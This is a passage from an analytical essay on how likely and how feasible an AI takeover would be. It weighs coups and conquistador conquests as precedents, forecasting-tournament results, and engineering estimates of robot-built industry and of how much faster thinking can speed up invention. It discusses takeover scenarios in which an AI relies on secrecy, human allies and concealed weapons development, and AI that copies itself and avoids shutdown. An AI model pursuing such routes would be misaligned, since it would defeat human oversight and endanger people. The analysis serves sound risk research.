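Coups are a closer match than famines for a takeover by an AI that wants control, especially one that people have already let into their institutions, because a famine doesn't put anyone in charge. Powell and Thyne (2011) introduced a worldwide dataset of coups, which they still update, in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. They count illegal, open attempts by soldiers or other insiders to remove a country's leader, and treat an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

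*coups and regimes* counts 491 coup attempts since 1950, of which 245, or about half, succeeded. But it covers more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), so a successful coup happened in only about 2% of country-years. The success rate per attempt is high partly because plotters wait until they think they can win, which an AI could also do.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* also records conspiracies. It lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026, so the success rate is 54% if the denominator excludes conspiracies and 41% if it includes them. The true figure is presumably lower, since nobody can list the plots that stayed secret and came to nothing. The success rate has also fallen over time. According to the Pew Research Center, well over half of attempts succeeded between 1946 and 1969, compared with a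 quarter of the 24 attempts from 2010 up to the one in Zimbabwe in 2017.

These figures show that insiders who try to seize a state succeed fairly often, but turning them into a rate for AI takeover would take a lot of guesswork. Holding one country's government for seven days is far less than controlling the world permanently, and a general who plans a coup already has soldiers who are used to obeying him.

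### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Outsiders with few soldiers have sometimes done even better. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes three European conquests from the early 1500s. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and by 1521 had overthrown the Aztec empire, which had several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took its emperor hostage and ruled through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Europeans, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

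Kokotajlo argues that Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso had better technology and were shrewder diplomats than their enemies, but not by a huge margin. They knew little about the places they invaded and fought among themselves. He concludes that an AI might not need godlike powers to take over, only a moderate advantage and some local allies. The allies were essential to the conquests. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native warriors.

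Several readers objected. Matthew Barnett argued that smallpox, not cunning, defeated the Aztecs and Incas. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that the Spanish would still have been hopelessly outnumbered even if disease had killed 90% of Indigenous Americans. Barnett thought a society that loses 90% of its people loses far more than 90% of its power, because it also loses its chain of command. He was also unimpressed by Afonso, who captured trading ports but did not conquer the great empires.

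Another reader quoted a military historian who considered the technological gap enormous. He thought Indigenous American armies were thousands of years behind, and that any one of steel, horses or disciplined formations would probably have been enough to beat them. If he is right, two of Kokotajlo's three examples are evidence about large advantages and don't support his claim about moderate ones.

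Kokotajlo briefly added a caveat about "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed.

The conquests don't provide a base rate, because he chose them for their success. He found Afonso by looking for a third example after the first two, and he says that the conquistadors had few failures but doesn't count those failures. The essay still does what he intended, which was to answer people who thought that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over, because a few clear exceptions are enough to refute a rule like that.

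### Whether AI belongs to any class

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote AI as Normal Technology, would reject most of these calculations, at least as a guide for governments. They admit that no event has a perfectly correct reference class and that the problem is one of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which an insurer can tolerate. Reference classes are harder to find for political events, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock defends using them even there. He points out that Greece had never left the euro, but other countries had withdrawn from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor think a reference class for extinction by AI is much harder still to find.

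Their contrast with asteroids helps show why. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates an asteroid's size to its frequency, so they can extrapolate to large impacts. Steinhardt extrapolates similarly from disasters, but has no physics from which to work out where the pattern stops. There is no agreed series of small cases from which to extrapolate to AI takeover.

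Freitas-Groff accepts that people can keep proposing rival reference classes indefinitely, which forecasters call "reference-class tennis". He thinks the exercise is still useful because some classes are more convincing than others and because it shows what a person has to believe to reach a given estimate. For example, anyone who thinks extinction is very likely is probably relying on the comparison with humans and other animals.

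That is a good reason to do the exercise, but a weaker reason to trust its results. The top of his range for extinction is more than 1,600 times the bottom, compared with the insurer's 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government shouldn't base a costly law on a number from such a range. But without a reference class, a confident claim that the risk is negligible has no better support than one that it is high.

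The economist Robin Hanson instead uses long-run trends to estimate how fast AI is likely to improve. He finds that the usual doom story requires a sharp break from those trends, along with several other unlikely assumptions. Critics call his choice of trends arbitrary. One of them compared AI development to the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Richard Feynman found laboratories storing too much uranium too close together. The critic argued that an accident there would have stayed local, because a nuclear chain reaction does not feed on the atmosphere. But a sudden gain in AI ability might set off further gains, and past trends can't rule this out.

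Hanson replied that his critic had no other basis for estimating rates and was only appealing to uncertainty. That is fair, since a possible event isn't necessarily a likely one. The critic answered that computer science gives a basis, because programs that can plan their way to almost any outcome are probably simple and so may not be far off. This engineering argument would need its own evidence. History doesn't settle the question in Hanson's favour either. By Freitas-Groff's count, about 18% of inventions that might have transformed the world did, so sharp breaks are uncommon but not so rare that a forecaster can assume there won't be one.

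### Choosing a class without choosing the answer

Choosing a reference class requires judgement, but an assessor can make it harder to pick one that gives a preferred answer by fixing the outcome and the period before looking at any numbers. Extinction within fifty years, permanent loss of control and a disaster that kills 1% of humanity each need different cases for comparison. The assessor also needs to convert a yearly rate before comparing it with a rate per invention.

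The rule for including cases should also come before the count, and it has to include failures. A list of attempted conquests should include the expeditions that drowned, starved or were defeated. If the rule is vague, as "threatening invention" is, two people can apply it separately and report both totals.

The cases in a reference class should resemble the scenario in how they work. Steinhardt's list of causes helps identify such cases because it focuses on things that copy themselves or coordinate, whatever they are made of. It is then worth calculating the base rate for several classes and priors, and publishing all the results, including any that undermine the argument.

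Adjustments come last, and each fact should count only once. If someone chooses the 50% figure for humans over the 6% figure for apes because AI will be unusually intelligent, they should not raise the estimate again for the same reason.

Karnofsky's scenario ends in lasting control and depends on secrecy and human allies, so under these rules the reference class includes coups, revolts and small conquests but not asteroids or mammoths. In the coup data, about half of insiders' attempts succeeded, though the rate has probably been lower in recent decades. Nobody has counted the small expeditions that failed, and none of the cases involved the whole world. An assessor can therefore give rough probabilities for some steps in Karnofsky's scenario, but has no base rate for the whole scenario.

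## What forecasters concluded, and how accurate they have been

A whole takeover scenario has no base rate, but an assessor can ask people with a good record of prediction how likely they think it is. The largest attempt to do this was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, recruited 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and similar dangers.

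*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first forecast alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers after discussion. Finally, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of argument. The organisers could not reward anyone in 2100 for correctly forecasting extinction, so they offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and correctly predicted other participants' forecasts.

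The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. For the wider category of catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

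The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, so the experts who finished may have been unusually interested in the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to do so for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how dangerous people think the world is in general, rather than from what they know about AI.

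The wording of the question can matter even more. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the wording affected the tournament's participants less, since they were used to probabilities or had already thought through their views. That is reasonable, but the experts' and superforecasters' estimates differed by a factor of only eight, so even a much weaker effect would matter.

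### Eight weeks of argument

Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about forecasting, offered another explanation in his Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament*. He suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, perhaps including some of the "AI experts", who might work on something like robot arms. He thought a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions would not be enough to absorb those arguments.

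The institute tested this idea in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the risk of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers or general researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

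The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays and questioned specialists from Open Philanthropy, DeepMind and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

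The main forecast was of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse in which the population stayed below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI that seized control but kept billions of people alive in a rich economy would not count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after coming to think that a takeover was more likely to end in something other than existential catastrophe.

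| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
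| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups' forecasts moved slightly closer together, but argument was not the main cause. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, a newly released language model. At the end, the sceptics' highest forecast was 2% and the concerned group's lowest was 2.4%, so the ranges still did not overlap.

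This seems to weaken Alexander's explanation, because the groups could summarise each other's arguments well and still disagreed. The institute calls this moderate evidence, which seems right for 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The forecasts of 60% of people dying also show that the dispute was not just about the last survivors in RAND's analysis. Leaving those survivors out raised the sceptics' median about eightfold, but the concerned group's figure was still 32 times as high.

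### Looking for a question that could settle it

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change somebody's forecast for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If it did, the sceptics would worry more. If years of progress produced no such finding, the concerned group would worry less. Even so, participants' answers implied that this question would on average narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48:

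(22.7 − 21.48) ÷ 22.7 ≈ 5%.

The effect is small partly because a forecast already takes account of what might happen. Someone's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person who puts catastrophe at 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower their forecast to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%:

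0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%.

This question would be fairly informative by the project's standards, but four times out of five the answer would change the person's forecast by less than five percentage points.

The two groups also differed on which questions were most informative. For the concerned participants, these were mostly about alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. For the sceptics, they were about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The sceptics put little weight on theoretical arguments for the danger but said demonstrations of it would shift their views. Economic growth and progress in many ordinary AI abilities, though often debated, were poor cruxes for both groups.

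### Four disagreements about the longer run

Nearly everyone in both groups expected AI to outperform people at most cognitive work by 2100. The groups disagreed about how much longer it would take AI to become far more capable than humans in every relevant field. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger.

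The 405-year gap between their dates for AI displacing humans comes mainly from the first of these. Some sceptics thought that an AI would also need strong physical abilities to do great harm, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people, much as Lee argues about mines and power lines. An engineering estimate can help assess these physical limits and answer RAND's question about killing every human, but it can't help predict an AI's goals or a government's reaction.

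These disagreements came from different base rates. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the sudden end of humanity very unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived, which is the comparison Freitas-Groff gave the most weight. Someone who starts there needs much less additional argument to reach 20%. One concerned participant lowered their forecast because they came to understand the animal record better, so at least one person treated the choice of base rate as a matter of evidence.

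The groups came much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years. This question covered more outcomes as well as more time. It included extinction, the loss of half the population through AI with the wrong goals, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10. A simple calculation shows that time alone cannot explain the change. If the sceptics' 30% came from a constant yearly risk, the chance of such an outcome in the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 would be

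1 − 0.7^(77/1000) ≈ 2.7%,

over 20 times their forecast of existential catastrophe. They must therefore expect the danger to grow after 2100, or think most of the bad outcomes would fall short of existential catastrophe, or both. Many sceptics did not regard themselves as complacent. One said that a 1% risk was a high risk, and another thought that a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies.

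### How far to trust a long argument

Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. Readers debated the same question after the institute posted a summary online.

One reader thought the concerned group had no choice but to make a complicated argument. Nobody has ever built an AI that surpasses humans, or a supply chain that runs without people, so a sceptic can simply say that these things must be hard. Anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain, step by step, why it will happen. Another reader accepted this but did not think it helped, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. If such an argument fails to persuade intelligent people chosen for their forecasting record, the reader said,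 that is a strong sign that it is wrong too. The worried side may also be biased, since being right would make them some of the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster has little to lose by moving from 0.1% to 2%.

A third reader pointed out that the concerned group had described its own case the other way round, saying that "non-extinction requires many things to go right". The sceptics' summary of the concerned position left this out. If survival needs a long series of successes, then the optimist is relying on many steps. Each side counts the steps needed to depart from the outcome it expects by default, so much of this dispute repeats the disagreement about base rates. The separate appeal to the superforecasters' record depends on whether that record extends to AI.

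### What happened to the short-range forecasts

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts from 2022 with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, that had been resolved by then. Superforecasters and domain experts had both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

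| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the olympiad, superforecasters predicted 2035 and experts predicted 2030. Forecasters had made similar errors before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a contest that Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, in which superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated AI test scores by the widest margin. Machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

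Across all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts did worse. They expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A general expectation of slow change would explain why superforecasters did better on carbon capture and worse on AI. Software advanced faster than the forecasters expected, and industrial equipment advanced more slowly. That difference matters for takeover scenarios, though a few technologies cannot establish a rule.

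Individual forecasters from either group also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly better than continuing the trend.

The superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, which gives them less reason for their low estimate of extinction risk if they based it partly on slow progress. But an AI can win a mathematics medal ten years earlier than forecast without having dangerous goals, and the win is no evidence about how hard it is to kill people on remote islands or how governments will respond. The sceptics in the 2023 project gave a 90% chance of very capable AI by 2100 but put the chance of catastrophe at around one in a thousand. Someone who agrees with them about goals and physical obstacles can accept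 that progress is fast and change their own estimate only a little.

Nor do the accuracy scores show whose estimate of extinction to believe. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their views of long-term risk. Waiting until 2100 would not help much either. If AI has not caused extinction by then, the superforecasters will have given that result a probability of 99.62% and the experts 97%. A person who had trusted the two groups equally would then trust the superforecasters with a probability of

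0.9962 ÷ (0.9962 + 0.97) ≈ 50.7%.

### The picture in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a standing group of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced these surveys. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the round of April and May 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts did. If AI outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work this century, the superforecasters' median date for this was 2047, and the experts' was 2050. It also reports that since the previous summer, superforecasters had raised their estimate of how important AI will be by 2040 about twice as much as experts had.

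In the next round, in May and June, experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* put the probability by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Slow progress means that AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress means that it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

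These answers give a rough idea of how much an error about the speed of progress should matter. The experts judged the danger to be five times as great under rapid progress as under slow progress. Multiplying the superforecasters' 2022 estimate of 0.38% by five would give about 1.9%, still below the 3% that AI experts gave at the time. The calculation is crude, because the two questions cover different disasters and the superforecasters did not assume that progress would certainly be slow. But it suggests that speed explains a good part of the gap between the two groups, though not all of it.

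In the rapid case, the experts gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Steinhardt's extrapolated rate of 0.2% a year would give a chance of about 14% by 2100, without accounting for advanced AI. The experts evidently think famine, plague and war are less dangerous than that rate implies, or expect AI to replace them as a cause.

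This survey would not count a bloodless takeover but would count an AI accident that killed a billion people, even if humans stayed in charge. Another survey, which AI Impacts ran in 2023, is more relevant. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the views of 2,778 researchers, about half of whom were asked how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The question set no date and did not separate losing control from dying, so respondents who expected a peaceful takeover could give the same number as those who expected extinction.

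Newer surveys have put much the same question to less informative groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a version of it to the audience at a Harvard event, whose mean answer beforehand was 50.5%. People who go to a talk on AI risk are likely to be worried already, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gave the question to 241 AI models, and almost all their answers named loss of control as the most likely cause. But language models learn from human writing, including earlier surveys and many arguments about AI risk, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

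## Estimating how hard the technology would be to build

The sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 forecasting project disagreed partly about physical obstacles. Eight weeks of argument did little to settle how large those obstacles are, but an engineer can at least estimate their size numerically.

In their Epoch AI essay on AI futurism, JS Denain and Anson Ho begin with Cotra's prediction that a vast population of superhuman AIs would have technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. They split this into two claims. They find it quite plausible that AIs would improve very quickly once they did all the AI research themselves. But they think hardly anyone has checked the second claim, that enough of these AIs could then build almost anything in a couple of years.

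To estimate how hard a technology would be to build, the assessor first defines it concretely. "Interstellar travel" is too vague, but a machine that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward is specific enough to analyse. The assumptions about the AIs must be just as specific, for example that each one can replace any remote worker and runs on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. The assessor then estimates how long these AIs would take to build the technology, or what resources they would need, and varies the assumptions to see how the answer changes.

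Denain and Ho prefer estimating how hard a technology would be to build over two easier methods. Some economists forecast how much AI would raise GDP, but even a hundredfold rise would not show whether anyone could build a particular weapon. Other writers point out that fruit fly populations can double in days. This proves that physical things can multiply quickly, but it is weak evidence about how quickly factories could. Denain and Ho know of only one person who has publicly made the kind of estimate they want.

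### A solar industry built by robots

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Damon Binder, a physicist at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), asks how fast robots could expand a solar power industry. He uses the energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to produce the energy that went into building it. A panel that took 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. The payback time limits how fast an economy that runs on such panels can grow, even if nothing else does.

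Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them, and most of their mass helps them survive decades outdoors. Binder designs a system to last one year. The panel is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting farmers lay over soil, with thin layers of a light-absorbing crystal called perovskite sealed inside. Robots unroll it and staple it to the ground. Power lines carry the electricity 1,000 km, and at night it comes from batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron.

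The whole system takes about 0.9 megajoules to build for each watt it delivers on average. A watt is one joule per second, so the payback time is

900,000 joules ÷ 1 joule per second = 900,000 seconds ≈ 10.4 days.

The factories also take energy to build. A slow-growing industry can spread that cost over decades of output, but a fast-growing one has mostly new factories, which have not produced much yet. Binder estimates this cost for 36 processes, from smelting aluminium to assembling batteries. If the industry grows at a rate λ per day, the factories add 154λ days to the payback time. The fastest possible growth rate is one divided by the total payback time:

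λ = 1 / (10.4 + 154λ)

This gives a growth rate of λ ≈ 0.054 per day, and a doubling time of ln 2 ÷ 0.054 ≈ 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. If the factories needed as much equipment as today's do, the system would still double in about 32 days.

The weakest assumption is that there are always enough robots. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and computer chips may limit growth more than energy does, because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. Some parts are also unproven. Nobody makes the perovskite cells at scale, and a catalyst that has to work in the batteries for a year has so far lasted only hundreds of hours. Binder used the AI model Claude to estimate how big the factories would be and how long they would take to build, which was two or three weeks for most. By comparison,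 *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives Tesla's Shanghai factory, built in 168 days, as an example of current best practice.

Even if every assumption holds, the 16-day figure applies only to an industry that already has the right factories in the right proportions. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also estimates growth for the whole economy, using government tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017. With 2017 production methods and robots doing all the work, output could double roughly every year. Growth would be slower at first, because the world has few autonomous robots and is short of the machine tools to make more. Starting from today's economy, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. A takeover scenario set soon after human-level AI arrives must also start from today's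 economy, so the four-year estimate is more relevant to it than the 16-day one.

Readers of the first part of the series suspected that advanced chips would slow things down further. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment such an economy needs, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by expanding the chip industry. One reader doubted that money could expand such a complex industry quickly. The reader has a point, because a cheap part can still delay everything that depends on it.

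An AI could also increase production before it had many robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a first stage in which AIs direct human workers and a second in which robots replace them. It estimates that the first stage would increase production about tenfold, because workers would be twice as productive, organisations would be three times as well run, and there would be twice as many manual workers. This would help an AI that still depended on people, as long as they kept following its instructions.

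### Probes to every reachable galaxy

Denain and Ho's other main example is spacecraft. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated what it would take to send self-copying probes to every galaxy humanity can still reach. They were interested in why nobody has seen any aliens. If such a journey is easy, aliens from millions of galaxies have had time to get here.

Their method is exploratory engineering, which means working out from known physics whether and how people could one day build a technology that is beyond them now. They admit that checking a design against physics is the easy part, and that estimating when or how anyone could build it is "a far more subtle task". To get around this difficulty, they assume that humans will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task that humans can do.

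The project begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use a tenth of the power to throw rock into space, where other machines turn half of it into solar collectors that beam more power back to the surface. Each batch takes five years to process, but the growing power supply makes each one much larger than the last. The machines take 31 years to dismantle Mercury completely, and they remove most of it in the last four.

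The collectors then power the launch. In the most expensive version, 1.52 billion probes leave at 80% of the speed of light, two for each galaxy. Each weighs 15 tonnes, nearly all of it the rocket that will slow it down, and needs about 9 × 10²⁰ joules, or 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules in total. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If the collectors turn a third of this into useful power and the launcher wastes half of that, the launch takes

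1.37 × 10³⁰ ÷ (3.8 × 10²⁶ × ⅓ × ½) ≈ 21,600 seconds,

or six hours.

The part of each probe that copies itself weighs 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg based this figure on nature, where an acorn weighing about a gram can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. Nobody has designed a 30-gram machine that can do the same on an asteroid. A detailed design from 1980 weighs 500 tonnes, about 17 million times as much. With that design, the six hours become 11,400 years. That is still a short time on the scale of a galaxy, so their argument about aliens still holds. But whether an AI could finish the job within a human lifetime depends on which of the two designs is assumed.

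The assumption of full automation is just as important, because the plan for Mercury needs machines that can mine, refine and repair without human help. The 31-year estimate also depends heavily on the five-year processing time, since it covers only about six rounds of processing. An AI that thought a thousand times faster would not finish much sooner unless it found a quicker way to turn rock into collectors.

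Both calculations also leave out most of the work of inventing the machines. They estimate how fast machines could multiply once somebody knows how to make them. Binder allows for "decades of engineering advances" in his design, and Armstrong and Sandberg give humanity a few millennia to develop AI and self-copying machines. A scenario in which AIs invent a decisive technology within months also needs an estimate of how long the inventing takes.

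### What faster thinking cannot hurry

One critic of takeover scenarios by Cotra, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky argues that invention depends at least as much on precision equipment, particular raw materials, experimental data and repeated tests as on the number and intelligence of researchers, which many takeover stories treat as the main limit. It also depends on skills that people learn only by doing the work. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from its first designs to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. The critic thinks an AI would likewise need years to develop a new weapon, and would find it hard to hide the equipment and staff.

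Some of these delays are serial bottlenecks, stages that cannot start until an earlier one finishes and cannot be shortened by more or faster thinking. Researchers who want to know how a material behaves after a year in sunlight can test a thousand samples at once, but they still have to wait a year or find a reliable way to speed up the damage. An AI with no interest in safety would have the same problem, because it would want to confirm that its weapon worked before revealing itself.

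The critic also points out that researchers now publish more than 100 times as many papers a year as they did seventy years ago, without any obvious acceleration in scientific progress. This is suggestive, but papers are a poor measure of discoveries, and later discoveries may simply be harder to make. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself in about a day to play Go better than any human, supports the critic more directly. Its designers spent much longer than a day developing it, and it could learn by playing against itself because the rules of Go are fully known, whereas scientists have to do experiments to learn how nature behaves.

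People who expect faster progress reply that ideas build on one another, so a society of AIs that thought and communicated much faster than humans would get through the same sequence of ideas sooner. They also argue that, besides doing theory, the AIs could design instruments, write the software that runs them and organise the laboratory, which would shorten some of the delays outside "thinking".

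A third reply is that better designers need fewer trials. People who race through video games finish far sooner than ordinary good players, even without exploiting bugs, because they know exactly what to do. Engineers also build something familiar much faster than they built the first one. An AI that started with a large set of hypotheses consistent with everything already known, and chose each experiment to eliminate as many as possible, might need only a small fraction of the usual number of trials. This seems the most important of the three replies, because it challenges the assumption that the amount of laboratory work is fixed. But in both examples somebody had already practised with the game or machine, so they don't show that intelligence can replace practice.

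The same people add that an AI needs only one technology in which thinking can replace most of the experiments. Suppose there are five candidates, each with a 10% chance of being like this. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them is would be

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

The chances are probably not independent, because the same shortage of precision equipment or reliable data could delay all five routes. The argument is still a good reason not to rule out every route after examining one.

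### Predictions that cost too much to compute

An AI could skip many experiments if it could simulate them accurately. A computational physicist who doubts takeover scenarios argues that it often couldn't, because some predictions need more computing power than anyone could supply, even when the laws of physics are known.

To describe *n* interacting particles exactly using quantum mechanics, a computer may have to store 2ⁿ numbers when each particle has only two possible states. For 50 particles, that is about 10¹⁵ numbers. For 300, it is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each extra particle doubles the work, so a computer a million times as powerful could handle only about 20 more particles, since 2²⁰ is about a million.

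Scientists therefore use approximations, which need much less computation but can be wrong in ways that only an experiment reveals. The physicist expects every plan for world domination to include steps that nobody can compute accurately. The AI would have to work out those steps by trial and error, which would take time, produce mistakes and give people a chance to notice.

The usual answer is that an inventor rarely needs an exact prediction. Nobody can calculate where every atom will end up after a nuclear explosion, but the people who built the bomb only needed to know that it would explode. Much of the world has regularities that an approximation can capture. For example, DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence without simulating every particle, often well enough to replace laboratory work that could take months or years.

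AlphaFold also shows that such a shortcut may require a lot of data. It learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. An AI could probably find similar shortcuts wherever comparable data exist, but for a kind of machine that nobody has built, somebody would first have to collect the data. Better general simulation might reduce that need. Some scientists think a lack of incentives has held such simulation back, since few employers pay anyone to combine many narrow methods into one broad tool.

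One reply to the physicist is that if experiments add only a few months, the delay would not help much, because hardly anyone is watching for the signs. The delay would indeed protect people only if they used it. A laboratory that orders unusual equipment for three years gives the authorities many more chances to notice than one that needs three weeks, but only if suppliers ask questions and somebody follows up on the answers.

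### How much time would be left

Amdahl's law makes the dispute easier to state. Computer engineers use it to calculate how much faster a program will run when they speed up only part of it. Suppose thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time, and AI makes that part *s* times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Take a project that would normally last fifteen years, as the F-35 did. If thinking takes 60% of the time and becomes 100 times faster, the project takes

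15 × (0.4 + 0.6/100) ≈ 6.1 years.

If thinking takes 95% of the time, it takes

15 × (0.05 + 0.95/100) ≈ 0.9 years.

| Share of the project spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11.0 years | 10.5 years | 10.5 years |
| 60% | 6.9 years | 6.1 years | 6.0 years |
| 80% | 4.2 years | 3.1 years | 3.0 years |
| 95% | 2.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.75 years |

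When thinking takes 60% of the time, going from 10 times faster to 100 times faster saves less than a year, and infinitely fast thinking would save only about another month. So two people who agree about how fast an AI thinks can still disagree about whether it would need one year or six.

These shares are only illustrations. We can't tell from the F-35's fifteen years how long its engineers spent designing and how long they spent waiting for parts, tests or decisions. Someone would have to use the records of real projects to identify the longest chain of steps that had to be done in sequence, then work out what was happening at each point in it. Comparing urgent projects with ordinary ones would show how much of the waiting disappears when money is not a constraint. The answer will also differ between technologies, since a programmer can test new code in seconds but a new drug may need years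 of trials.

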